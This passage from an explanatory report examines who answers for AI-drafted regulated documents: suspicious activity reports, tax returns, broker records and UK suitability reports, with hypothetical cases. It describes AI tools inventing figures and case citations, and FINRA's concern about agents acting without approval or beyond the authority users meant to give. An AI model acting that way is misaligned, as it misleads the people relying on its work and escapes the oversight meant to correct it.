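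Senior staff can be personally liable. FinCEN fined Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money transmitter MoneyGram, $1 million in 2014 over failures that included not filing reports, and he settled for $250,000 in 2017. In 2020 it fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000. The bank had capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software to match the number of staff available to review them. Both men had much more power over the process than an analyst has, so these penalties are poor examples of Elish's moral crumple zone.

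Hale has little recourse. Federal law protects banks and their employees from civil lawsuits over these reports so that fear of being sued doesn't deter reporting. It also forbids them to reveal that a report exists. When Webb's salary was wrong, the lender's auditor at least had a payslip to show her. Hale may never learn that an AI system misdescribed his deposits, so the bank's own reviewers are his main protection.

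The bank can still ask Hale about the money. In September 2026, FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed that staff may discuss suspicious transactions with customers as long as they do not disclose the report, according to The National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications* (2026). An analyst could ask him how much cash the car wash takes in each week. An AI system can't do so unless the bank has built it to contact customers.

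The same secrecy rule affects the drafting system's logs. A prompt asking a model to draft a report on Hale would reveal that the bank was preparing one, so the bank would have to restrict access to the prompts, including access by the supplier's support staff. The masking step in Co-Investigator AI reduces this risk, but the system puts the names back into the draft, so the stored drafts need the same protection.

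### What the agencies have said about AI drafting

FinCEN does not appear to have published a position on AI-drafted narratives as of December 2026. The nearest statement is from December 2018, when FinCEN and the banking agencies jointly encouraged banks to try new approaches to anti-money-laundering compliance, including AI. They said an unsuccessful pilot should not in itself lead supervisors to criticize a bank. They wrote this before banks had language models that could draft a report.

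The October 2025 answers don't discuss AI drafting either. One footnote leaves in place both banks' ability to use "appropriately tailored automated monitoring systems" and a 2019 letter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, about one bank's plan to streamline its structuring reports. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for compliance programmes, but they don't cover the effective use of AI, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026).

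*SCAFDS* claims that its sourcing method implements the documentation requirements of three sets of official guidance, including FinCEN's guidance on narratives. Naik and colleagues say their system aligns narratives with regulators' expectations. Neither paper reports that a regulator examined its system. A bank that relied on these claims would still have to satisfy its own examiner, who would judge the filed report by the same standards as one written by an investigator.

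### Alerts that close without a record

Banks close most alerts without filing because the activity turns out to be innocent. The October 2025 answers confirm that a bank has no duty to document a decision not to file. If it chooses to, "a short, concise statement" will usually be enough. FinCEN had previously encouraged such records but not required them. In September 2025, Treasury under secretary John Hurley acknowledged banks' complaints that supervisors in practice expected ever more documentation, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

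This sensibly spares analysts hours of explaining routine activity, such as a restaurant's weekly cash deposits. But it also means that the bank's records differ depending on the outcome. If the bank reports Hale, it must keep the supporting documents for five years. If it closes his alert, other rules still require it to keep the transaction records, but it need not record which transactions anyone looked at or why they seemed harmless.

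When a person closes an alert without a note, an auditor can ask her about it later. She may remember the teller's note or admit that she never opened it. If an AI system closed Hale's alert, nobody could ask it what it had considered, and rerunning it might give a different answer, so the only evidence would be whatever the software had logged.

A bank could fix this by having software record the alert, the documents the model received, the model's version and the reason it gave. The objection to documenting these decisions was the staff time it took, and software would take almost none. The model's stated reason might not be the real one, but the list of documents would show whether it had received the teller's note. Some banks may still prefer not to keep a log that an examiner could use against them, and the October 2025 answers do not require one.

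A missed fact can also go uncorrected after a bank files. FinCEN confirms in its answers that a bank need not review the customer separately afterwards to see whether the activity has continued, provided its general monitoring is reasonably designed to catch continuing activity. If the first report on Hale left out the wire, the bank might have no scheduled review that would find the omission.

### Bank of America's monitoring system

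On 13 October 2026 FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion for failing to report suspicious activity properly. The Treasury said the bank admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act (KSAT, *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine*, 2026). The OCC imposed a $750 million penalty, which counts towards the $1.2 billion (IBTimes UK, *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties*, 2026). A separate settlement over sanctions cost the bank another $11.6 million.

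The case concerns automated monitoring, and nothing in the published findings suggests that generative AI drafted the bank's reports. Crowley and Priamursky (2026) write in a law firm's briefing, *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, that the software followed fixed rules the bank's investigators had programmed, and that it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all.

This kind of system typically gives points for risky features and sends a case to an investigator only if the total passes a threshold. Bank of America's own tests repeatedly showed that the points were miscalibrated and that cases below the threshold should have been reported, according to The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026). In 2021 the bank nevertheless lowered the points overall, describing the change in terms of "case load reduction". Each year from 2019 to 2023, 18% to 44%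 of the suspicious activity the system captured never reached an investigator, Crowley and Priamursky report. In 2024, 200,000 alerts had no investigator assigned.

The bank later revised the settings and found nearly 8,900 reports it should have filed, covering about $4 billion, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). It could presumably find them because a system with fixed rules gives an old case the same score every time, so the bank could lower the threshold and see which cases now passed. Its brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, also lowered its threshold in December 2023 and then filed numerous reports on activity that nobody had investigated, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. A bank whose AI system had closed the alerts might find such a search harder, especially if it had kept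 no log.

When an analyst cleared an alert as a false positive, the software automatically released later payments that met the same criteria, so one mistaken clearance could become a permanent rule without anyone deciding that it should. An AI system that learns from how analysts closed earlier alerts could easily repeat this fault, and it would be harder to notice because there would be no written rule to find.

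Crowley and Priamursky argue that if a tool with readable rules can fail for nearly seven years, AI tools that are harder to validate carry greater risks. That may be true, but the bank's tests had found the problem, and its managers did not act on them. In December 2024 the OCC had also ordered the bank to fix its programme, listing unsafe practices in monitoring models, staffing, audit and training, among other areas (OCC, 2024). Regulators were still finding failures more than a year later.

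The bank was reluctant to adopt better settings because of the cost. It estimated that they would produce about 16,000 more investigations a month and require 750 more employees, or roughly one investigation per person per working day. AI drafting might reduce that reluctance by making each investigation cheaper. It might also lead managers to expect three a day from the same analyst, who would then have less than three hours on each case to find out where a customer like Hale had sent the money.

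## Tax returns prepared by software

US taxpayers have to sign their own returns, and they have used software to fill them in for decades. Some have argued in the US Tax Court, which hears disputes with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), that the software caused their mistakes. The court has therefore had to decide how far people answer for forms that a program filled in.

### What the taxpayer signs

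In the signature line, quoted in Don't Mess With Taxes' *TurboTax defense dismissed … again*, the taxpayer declares under penalty of perjury that she has examined the return and that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, it is "true, correct, and complete". Someone who signs without looking, as the robo-signers did, makes a false statement even if every number is right. Wilfully signing a return that one does not believe to be true is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

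Honest mistakes usually lead to a civil penalty instead. The U.S. Tax Court's *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011) describes a penalty of 20% of the underpayment that results from a substantial understatement. An understatement is substantial if it exceeds $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. If the correct tax is $40,000 and the return shows $34,000, the taxpayer owes the missing $6,000, interest and a $1,200 penalty. The same 20% applies to smaller underpayments that result from negligence.

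A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by proving that she had reasonable cause for the mistake and acted in good faith. Judges decide this case by case, and the most important factor is generally how much effort she made to work out the right tax.

### Taxpayers who blamed the software

In 2000 the Tax Court remarked that "tax preparation software is only as good as the information one inputs into it", and judges have since repeated the line. The best-known attempt to blame software came in 2010, from a Ms Lam who had used TurboTax to prepare joint returns for 2004 and 2005. According to TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects “Geithner Defense”* (2010), she put her real estate expenses and unrelated losses on a single Schedule C, the form for business income. Kiplinger's *Tax Error?* reports that some of those losses came from selling securities and belonged elsewhere.

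Lam compared herself to Timothy Geithner, who had used TurboTax when he underpaid tax on his income from the International Monetary Fund and still became Treasury secretary. The court found that no flaw in the software had caused her errors and upheld the penalty.

Later taxpayers fared little better, as shown by the U.S. Tax Court's opinions in *Bartlett v. Comm'r* (2012) and *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012) and by The Tax Adviser's summary, *Taxpayer Cannot Blame Software*.

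| Case | What the IRS disputed | Court's answer to the software excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett, 2012 | $43,668 of unpaid tax | She had made the wrong entries herself |
| Morales, 2012 | An $8,000 credit for first-time home buyers, claimed by each of two people | Misusing the software is no defence |
| Bulakites, 2017 | Deductions, including a loss from an earlier year that he could not document | The software is only as good as its input |

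The Busches had a better argument because they said they had typed the right number. They had paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest, but their software did not accept cents and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125. According to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen*, the judge accepted that people make honest mistakes with software and that not every mistake deserves a penalty. He still upheld this one in February 2022 (Kroh, 2022, *Tax Court Upholds IRS Penalty Over Mistaken Software Entry*). He held that the couple's real mistake was failing to review the return before filing it. The deduction was two columns wider than the figures around it, and even a quick glance would probably have caught it.

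Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney, successfully contested a penalty for an error he made using tax software. His wife had received interest from a family trust, reported on a Schedule K-1, a form neither of them had seen before. Olsen bought a more sophisticated version of his tax software to handle the form. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake entering the rest, so the interest did not appear on the return. He reviewed the return and ran the software's own checks but missed the error. The IRS sought a penalty of $1,859 on $9,297 of unpaid tax. The court cancelled the penalty because it found that he had made an isolated error while trying to get the return right.

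Neither Olsen nor the Busches noticed the error before filing. Olsen's was much harder to notice because his return lacked a number, while the Busches' return had an absurd one. Olsen could also prove that he had tried to file correctly. He had paid for the upgrade, and the trust's name on the return showed that he had not been hiding the income.

Neither decision is a precedent, because the court decided both under its simplified procedure for small cases. Marr, in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, argues that the court was wrong to accept the TurboTax defence in Olsen's case. Mock and Shurtz (2014), in *The TurboTax Defense*, criticize the courts for missing a chance to say when the defence is justified, and want the Treasury to write rules for it.

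### What a paid preparer adds

Anyone paid to prepare a federal return, or to help prepare one, needs a preparer tax identification number, according to the IRS. The main preparer and the client both sign the return, and the preparer declares that it is based on all the information the preparer has. Only individuals can hold these numbers, so an AI system can't sign as the preparer.

For some tax benefits that people often claim wrongly, such as the earned income credit for low-paid workers, the preparer must also complete a checklist, ask questions if the client's answers seem wrong, and keep the records for three years. The records must show how, when and from whom the preparer obtained the information. This requirement long predates the use of language models to draft returns, but it covers only those benefits.

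The broader professional duties come from Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who represent taxpayers before the IRS. It requires due diligence in preparing, approving and filing returns, and the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) can seek to have offenders censured, suspended, disbarred or fined. But the rules mainly bind lawyers, certified public accountants and enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS). A federal appeals court held in 2014 that preparing returns does not by itself count as practice before the IRS, as the IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes. Someone with no licence can therefore prepare hundreds of returns a year for money without being subject to Circular 230, unless they have joined a voluntary IRS programme.

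This limits the reach of the OPR's first guidelines on generative AI, dated 24 June 2026. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reproduces them in full. The guidelines create no new duties, but under existing ones practitioners must verify the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces, and cannot rely on AI alone. They should document both their use of AI and their checks. The people who run a firm must have procedures for staff training, accuracy monitoring and outside tools, and risk discipline themselves if they recklessly fail to. The guidelines also cover disclosure, under the heading of fees. Practitioners should tell clients what AI did, in as much detail as needed, and pass on the savings.

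The OPR doesn't say how thorough the checking has to be or what a record of it should contain. Its one example from outside the legal profession is a settlement with a customer, not a disciplinary case, in which Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government report containing invented quotations and references.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) added a section on reliance on tools to its tax standards, which took effect in 2024. Its *Introductory guidelines for responsible AI use in federal tax practice* (2026) says members may use AI, with human oversight and accountability. The IRS is also merging its Office of Professional Responsibility with the office that issues preparer numbers, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. A single office might find it easier to reach unlicensed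 preparers, but the merger doesn't change who is subject to Circular 230.

### Twelve thousand miles that nobody drove

Suppose Elena Ruiz, a freelance photographer, gives her accountant a folder of invoices and receipts for 2025. An AI system drafts her return and enters 12,000 miles of business driving, which no document in the folder mentions. At the IRS rate of 70 cents a mile, the deduction is $8,400, which cuts her tax by, say, $2,900. The accountant approves the return, Ruiz signs it, and a year later the IRS asks for her mileage log.

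Ruiz owes the $2,900 and interest, no matter who invented the miles. The 20% penalty would be $580, and because she underpaid by less than $5,000, the IRS would have to argue that she was negligent. She could reply that she had relied on a professional. The Tax Court accepts this defence if the adviser was competent and the client supplied complete and accurate information and relied on the advice in good faith. Mitchell Williams' *The Case Against Do-It-Yourself Tax Returns* contrasts this defence with reliance on software, which has repeatedly failed. Procedurally Taxing points out that a client who relies on a professional must still catch obvious mistakes. Ruiz should have noticed the error if she doesn't own a car, though 12,000 miles might look about right if she drives to weddings every weekend.

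An accountant who prepares a return and takes an unreasonable position on it faces a penalty of $1,000 or half the fee for the work, whichever is greater, and at least $5,000 if the conduct was wilful or reckless. The regulations allow an excuse if the accountant followed their normal office practice and that practice would rarely let such an error through. A log showing that someone opened the source for every deduction would be good evidence for this excuse, while an approval logged after 20 seconds would point towards recklessness.

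Circular 230 generally lets a practitioner rely in good faith on what a client says, unless it looks wrong or incomplete. The OPR's guidelines don't extend this to what an AI system produces. If Ruiz had told the accountant that she drove 12,000 miles, the accountant could probably have used the figure, but it came from the AI system and needed checking. Figures from a client and figures from an AI system look identical on the finished return, so the accountant needs a source link for each entry to know which duty applies.

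The software supplier does not sign the return, but since 1985 the IRS has taken the view that a company selling tax software can count as a preparer if its program does more than mechanical work. The supplier might therefore face preparer penalties. In practice, if the return is wrong, the accountant would more likely seek compensation from the supplier under their contract, and the client would seek it from the accountant.

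### Invented cases before UK tax tribunals

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a tax return prepared by a language model. The closest rulings concern AI-written arguments in tax disputes. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), Felicity Harber appealed against a penalty of about £3,265 for not telling the UK tax authority, HMRC, that she owed capital gains tax on a property she had sold. She argued that she had a reasonable excuse and gave the First-tier Tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had supposedly won on similar grounds.

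None of the nine cases Harber cited in her appeal existed. She said that a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied them, and accepted that AI might have generated them. The tribunal found that AI had generated them and that she had not known they were invented. She suggested that this made little difference because there were probably real cases like them. The judge disagreed, because looking for invented cases wastes time and public money. Harber lost the appeal, as she would have without the invented cases, and received no extra punishment for citing them.

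Tribunals have been fairly lenient towards people without lawyers. In *Zzaman v HMRC* (2025), a taxpayer used AI to write his case about child benefit, and the decisions it cited were real but did not support his argument. The tribunal warned about using such tools without human checks. Later that year, in *HMRC v Gunnarsson*, the Upper Tribunal found non-existent decisions in a taxpayer's written argument. It did not criticise him heavily, because he had no legal training, but it warned that it might take such conduct very seriously in future. Lawyers face harsher consequences, and in June 2025 the High Court said that those who cite fake cases risk referral to their regulator and, in the worst cases, contempt of court proceedings.

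In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), the tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents in a procedural dispute. He said he had checked the summaries, made the decision himself, and was responsible for it because his name was at the end.

### How far the software rulings carry over

Most of the American rulings rest on the idea that the taxpayer typed in the mistake. Conventional software applies fixed rules to the user's entries, so she can usually find an error by comparing the return with what she entered. A language model reading a folder of documents can add a number that nobody entered. Ruiz could truthfully say that she had supplied correct information and the software had produced an incorrect result.

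The Busches said almost the same thing, and it didn't help them. The judge reasoned that their mistake was not reviewing the return. That reasoning doesn't depend on how the error arose, so it would also apply to an AI draft. It is less clear how carefully a taxpayer has to check. A $2 million deduction is easy to notice, but language models are good at producing plausible figures, and a court that excused Olsen for missing a blank might excuse Ruiz for missing a believable number.

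The kind of error should matter too. Procedurally Taxing suggests that taxpayers who blame software do better when the error is about how to treat an item for tax than when it is a clerical slip anyone could have spotted. That seems fair for AI, since Ruiz knows whether she drove 12,000 miles but may not know whether the tax code lets her deduct the full cost of a camera in one year. Reviewers in Beck's experiment caught most wrong digits and missed most errors they could spot only by knowing a rule. But Lam lost even though her mistake was about tax treatment.

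A chatbot's answer might not count as advice either, because the Treasury's regulations define advice as the analysis or conclusion of a *person* other than the taxpayer. A taxpayer who asked a language model about the camera might therefore be treated like Lam, even if the answer read like an accountant's letter.

Taxpayers are still much better placed than the subpostmasters, who could not see the data behind their accounts, because taxpayers usually have their own receipts. It is harder for them to prove what happened between gathering those receipts and filing the return. Olsen could show care partly because he had typed the trust's details himself. A taxpayer who uploads a photograph of a Schedule K-1 types nothing, so if the AI system leaves out the interest, she would need the uploaded image, the draft and the supplier's log to show that she had provided the form.

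## Brokers' records of AI prompts, drafts and approvals in the United States

US tax rules mostly let accountants decide which drafts and logs to keep. Broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers, have much less choice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, sets which records they must keep, for how long and in what form. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees, adds rules on who must review what employees write. These rules cover emails to clients in detail but don't address the AI prompts used to write them.

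### Who reviews and who approves

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and gives the firm final responsibility for it. Registered principals, who are supervisors with a FINRA qualification, must review employees' business emails and internal messages, but they don't have to read every one. A firm can select messages by risk and let most emails go out unread if it trains its staff and checks afterwards that they follow its procedures.

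A review record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. The rule adds that "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." This standard is sensible, but a log can't easily show that a principal met it, since viewing times revealed little in Beck's experiment.

A principal may delegate parts of the review to people without a registration, but remains ultimately responsible. The rule refers to "persons", so it's unclear whether handing the work to an AI system counts as delegation. Either way, the principal would probably have to answer for what the system missed. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, anticipates that firms will rely on generative AI for supervision and suggests that their procedures address the model's accuracy.

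The rule also protects the reviewer's authority to refuse approval. Supervisors generally can't supervise their own work, report to the people they supervise or have those people set their pay. Small firms can make exceptions if they document why.

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a principal to approve a retail communication, meaning a message to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, before the firm uses it. There are exceptions for material that promotes nothing and for posts in interactive online forums. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm may review afterwards. For a retail communication, the firm must keep a copy and record the dates of use, the principal's name and the date of approval. It must also record the source of any table, chart or graph, but not of individual sentences.

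In a May 2024 FAQ answer, FINRA confirmed that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system generates them. An earlier answer lets firms link to further details but does not let them rely on a link to correct a statement that is misleading on its face. An AI-written sentence that misleads a client would therefore break the rule even if it included a working link to its source.

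FINRA applies the same audience categories to chatbots, but prior approval is awkward here because a principal can't approve an answer before the customer asks the question. The approval rule may change. In July 2026, FINRA asked for comments in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) on changing how firms supervise and review retail communications. *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this one of the most significant efforts of its kind in over a decade.

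### The legal definition of an audit trail

SEC Rule 17a-4 sets how long brokers must keep records. Its current text is in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, under the title *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. A firm must keep business communications, "and any approvals thereof", for three years. It must keep customers' account information for at least six years after collecting or updating it, or after the account closes if that is earlier.

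From 1997, firms that kept these records electronically had to store them in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. Many built separate systems for this, and in the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) the regulator acknowledged that its examiners rarely asked for those copies unless they suspected tampering. The 2022 amendments let firms use their ordinary business systems instead, provided that the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include:

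1. all changes to the record and deletions of any part of it;
2. the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes the record;
3. the identity of the individual who did so, "if applicable";
4. any other information needed to ensure that the record is authentic and reliable, and to re-create the original if someone changes or deletes it.

Some firms and trade associations had asked for a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls", like that of the US commodity futures regulator. The SEC refused because it wanted a testable outcome. For example, an examiner can pick an account record that changed in May and check whether the firm can produce the April version.

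This rule would have forced Fujitsu to log its staff's remote changes to branch accounts. It would not have given the subpostmasters access to those logs, because it requires firms to produce records for regulators, not customers.

The definition is narrower than the audit trail that Anna Webb's brokerage needed, because it starts with the final record. The SEC's original proposal also covered "interim iterations", and firms asked whether that included drafts. The SEC dropped the phrase and said the requirement does not cover drafts unless another rule requires firms to keep them. It gave the example of the daily list of trades, which a firm's software may update constantly. The firm needs an audit trail only for the finished list.

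A commenter pointed out that automated processes often act on records, so the SEC confirmed that the audit trail must include the times of automated actions but must identify the actor only when it was a person. If an AI system changes a customer's retirement date at 3:12 pm, the trail must show the change and the time. Nothing explicitly requires it to name the system, the model version or the instruction. The fourth item might require this, since it is hard to vouch for a record without knowing which software wrote it.

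Elsewhere in the rule, the SEC lets firms regenerate their reports on unusual account activity instead of storing them. If software changes in the previous 18 months have made the old format unavailable, the firm must explain each change that affected the report. If it can't reproduce the report at all, it must provide the parameters that generated it. A brokerage whose AI supplier retires a model is in much the same position, but this provision covers only reports on unusual account activity.

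### From a client meeting to an email

FINRA's member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise text and extract information from it. Suppose Carlos Vega, a broker, has a video call with his client Ruth Abbott on 14 October 2026. She tells him that she will retire in 2028, not 2031, and needs $60,000 next spring for a new roof. An AI tool transcribes the call, and Vega asks it for a summary.

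The first draft leaves out the $60,000, so Vega deletes the draft and asks the tool for another that lists every planned withdrawal. The second draft includes the roof withdrawal but gives Abbott's retirement year as 2031. Vega corrects the year and saves the text as an account note. He then has the tool draft an email to Abbott confirming what she said, changes the greeting and sends it. A principal reads the email a week later as part of a sample.

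| Item | Must the firm keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the call | Unsettled | The rule names only certain recordings, and doesn't address a transcript made by choice |
| Messages typed in the call's chat window | Yes, three years | FINRA treats them as correspondence |
| Vega's prompts | Unsettled | They may or may not be communications |
| Deleted first draft | Probably not | The SEC excluded drafts that no other rule covers |
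| Correction from 2031 to 2028 | Probably not | He made it before saving the note |
| Account note | Yes, six years where it updates her account information | It is a customer account record |
| Email | Yes, three years | It is correspondence |
| Principal's review | Yes, three years | The firm needs written evidence of it |

The argument for keeping prompts is that Rule 17a-4 covers internal memoranda and communications about the firm's business, and Vega typed a message about a client. FINRA's 2019 guidance, *Digital Communication*, adds that a firm that permits an app must preserve the business communications on it. The argument against is that nobody received the prompt, so it resembles a search query or a spreadsheet formula, which firms don't normally treat as correspondence.

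Whether a firm must keep a prompt may depend on details that have little to do with its content. If Vega had typed the same words in a group chat where colleagues could read them, they would be an internal communication. Under Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's standard for recommendations to retail customers, brokers must also keep the information they collect from a customer to make a recommendation. If Vega typed that Abbott's husband had lost his job and the tool left it out of the note, the prompt might be the firm's only record of it.

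If Vega had saved the note with 2031 in it and fixed it the next morning, a firm using the audit-trail method would have to keep both versions. Because he corrected the date before saving, the firm can apparently discard the wrong version. The required trail therefore need not include errors that a person catches while checking the AI system's work before saving. A firm that wanted to know how often the tool gets dates wrong would have to log drafts voluntarily.

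FINRA requires that it be possible to tell from the records who prepared and reviewed outgoing correspondence. Vega is presumably the preparer of the email, although the tool wrote nearly all of it. If he sent the same promotional email to 40 clients within 30 days, a principal would have to approve it first. It's less clear whether that applies if the tool rewrites the email for each client, because the definition doesn't specify how different two versions must be to count separately.

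Abbott has some protection that Marcus Hale lacked. FINRA requires firms to have a documented way to confirm changes to account information with the customer or notify them of the changes, so she might notice a wrong retirement year.

Suppose, though, that neither of them noticed the error. Abbott retires in 2028, finds that her savings are in riskier funds than she wanted and complains. The firm can show that Vega saved the note on 14 October and that nobody has altered it since. Without the transcript, it can't show whether Abbott said 2031, the tool misheard her or Vega typed it himself. Vega would appear responsible because his is the only name on the records.

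### What FINRA says about logs and agents

In the generative AI section of its 2026 report, published in December 2025, FINRA says firms "may want to consider" monitoring prompts and outputs, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". It also suggests they consider tracking which model version they used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. FINRA reminds firms that existing record rules apply to generative AI, but does not say there whether a prompt is a record.

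Law firms have read the FINRA section differently. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) presents the logs as something FINRA encourages firms to consider, in more detail than the year before. Covington says that firms need to review and retain chatbot outputs according to their audience. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further, saying that firms must preserve the data showing how an automated system reached its result and should treat logs of its intermediate steps as Rule 17a-4 records. That may be prudent, but the FINRA section does not require it.

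The report also discusses AI agents for the first time. The risks it describes include agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and tasks with so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent and how to track and restrict its actions.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, describes what FINRA staff learned from talking to firms. AI agents were moving from discussion into early use, for example to run business workflows with minimal human intervention or to monitor money-laundering alerts. The post states that it creates no new legal requirements or interpretations and does not relieve firms of any existing obligations.

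Those existing obligations leave an agent considerable freedom. An agent might listen to Abbott's call, update her account and email her without involving Vega. The rules don't require anyone to approve an email to a single client in advance, so the agent could apparently send it, provided that the firm supervises such emails afterwards. But the records must show who prepared the email, and no person did. If the firm entered Vega's name, he would be answerable for an email he had never seen, making him an example of Elish's moral crumple zone. When he corrected the draft in the earlier example, by contrast, he had a fair chance to find the mistake. Naming the agent and the person who authorised it to send emails would be more honest, though FINRA hasn't said whether that would satisfy the rule.

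### Fines for missing messages

The SEC's largest campaign over missing records concerned "off-channel" messages, which employees sent through personal phones and apps that their firms did not archive. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $125 million and admitted that it had not kept business messages its employees sent by text, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The employees included supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy against such messages.

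The SEC said in November 2024 that the campaign had led to charges against more than 100 firms and over $2 billion in penalties. More than 70 of those firms paid over $600 million in the 2024 fiscal year. The firms included investment advisers and credit rating agencies as well as broker-dealers. In January 2025, twelve more firms agreed to pay a total of about $63 million.

Failing to keep a required record is itself a violation, so the SEC did not have to prove that any missing message concealed a fraud or cost a customer money. It gave credit for candour in September 2024, when it imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported its own recordkeeping failures.

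These cases involved messages between people, so they don't settle whether a prompt counts as a communication. They better indicate what could happen if Vega pasted Abbott's transcript into a chatbot on his own phone and then sent her the result from that phone. The firm would have no copy of the prompt or the email, and no control over her information. Debevoise warns about off-channel use of generative AI and suggests that firms provide approved tools. A ban alone seems unlikely to work, since J.P. Morgan already had one.

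### The case against keeping every prompt

A firm that has seen competitors pay penalties for missing records may decide to keep everything. Storage would cost little. If 500 brokers each wrote 30 prompts a day for 250 days, the 3.75 million prompts and their answers would take up about 75 gigabytes, assuming 20 kilobytes for each prompt and its answer.

Supervising prompts would cost more than storing them. If prompts are internal communications, the broker needs procedures for reviewing them. Reading 1% of them, or 37,500 prompts, would take 625 hours at a minute each. The broker may also have to involve its AI supplier, because Rule 17a-4 requires an outside company that maintains a broker's required records to file an undertaking with the SEC to let officials examine them. The 2022 amendments let cloud providers file a less demanding undertaking, but only if the broker can access the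 records without the provider's help. An AI supplier that holds the only copy of the logs might not qualify, in which case the broker would have to copy them into its own system.

The privacy objection is stronger. During the call, Abbott might mention her husband's cancer to explain why she is retiring early. Vega could reasonably leave that out of the note, but a transcript would preserve it for years. Brokers also have reasons to object. A broker who knows that a supervisor may read every prompt might be reluctant to ask the tool a basic question about bonds, and might ask it on a personal phone instead. Logging everything could then cause the off-channel use it was supposed to prevent.

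Firms also worry about lawsuits. A prompt such as "make the exit fee sound smaller" would be damaging evidence in a customer's claim. That is a poor reason to delete it, since the customer deserves to see it. But a long archive also contains clumsy but innocent prompts, which the firm's lawyers would have to search and explain. Deleting prompts gives firms only limited protection, because US litigants must preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and the AI supplier may have a copy. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence.

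A firm could reasonably keep records of how it produced any text that enters a customer's account or leaves the firm. For Abbott's note, that means the draft as Vega first saw it, the parts of the transcript the draft relied on, the model version and the text he approved. The firm could delete abandoned prompts and drafts after, say, 90 days, unless someone complains.

Not keeping discarded drafts would lose some useful evidence. Vega reran the tool because it had left something out, but another broker might rerun it until the summary no longer mentioned a client's objection to a risky fund. If the firm at least logged the number of discarded drafts, a supervisor could ask why one client's note took nine attempts.

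## Investment advice reports and individual accountability in the United Kingdom

UK rules focus more on individual responsibility than US securities rules, which specify the records a broker must keep but barely address who at the firm chose the AI tool. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) began with banks in 2016 and has covered nearly all financial firms since the end of 2019. It requires every senior manager to have a written statement of their responsibilities. A manager can therefore face consequences for an error in an AI-prepared document they never saw.

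### What a suitability report has to contain

Suppose Helen Marsh, a 61-year-old teacher, inherits £180,000 and consults Tom Brennan, one of twelve financial advisers at his firm. At their meeting in September 2026, she tells him that she shouldn't need the money for ten years. Later in the meeting, she mentions that she wants to give her son £60,000 towards a flat in 2028. An AI tool transcribes the meeting and drafts a suitability report, which explains to a client why a recommendation suits them. The draft recommends investing the whole sum in a portfolio mostly of shares. Brennan reads it, corrects the name of a fund and sends it to Marsh.

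When a firm advises a retail client on investments such as funds and shares, the FCA's rules require it to give the client a report on the advice, normally before the transaction goes ahead. The rules also specify what the report must cover.

| Required content | In Marsh's report |
|---|---|
| An outline of the advice | Correct |
| How the advice meets her objectives | Leaves out the gift to her son |
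| The investment term she needs | Ten years for all the money, although she needs a third of it in two |
| Her knowledge and experience | Correct |
| Her attitude to risk | Correct |
| Her capacity for loss | Overstated, because a fall in the market would shrink the deposit |

Separate rules for products such as personal pensions set much the same requirements, and also require the report to explain any possible disadvantages.

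The firm has two separate duties. It must first collect the facts about Marsh and assess whether the investment is suitable, and then write the report. Under a rule written with automated advice in mind, using an electronic system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for the assessment. Unlike a taxpayer, Brennan doesn't have to attest to anything, and his name appears at the bottom of the letter mostly by custom.

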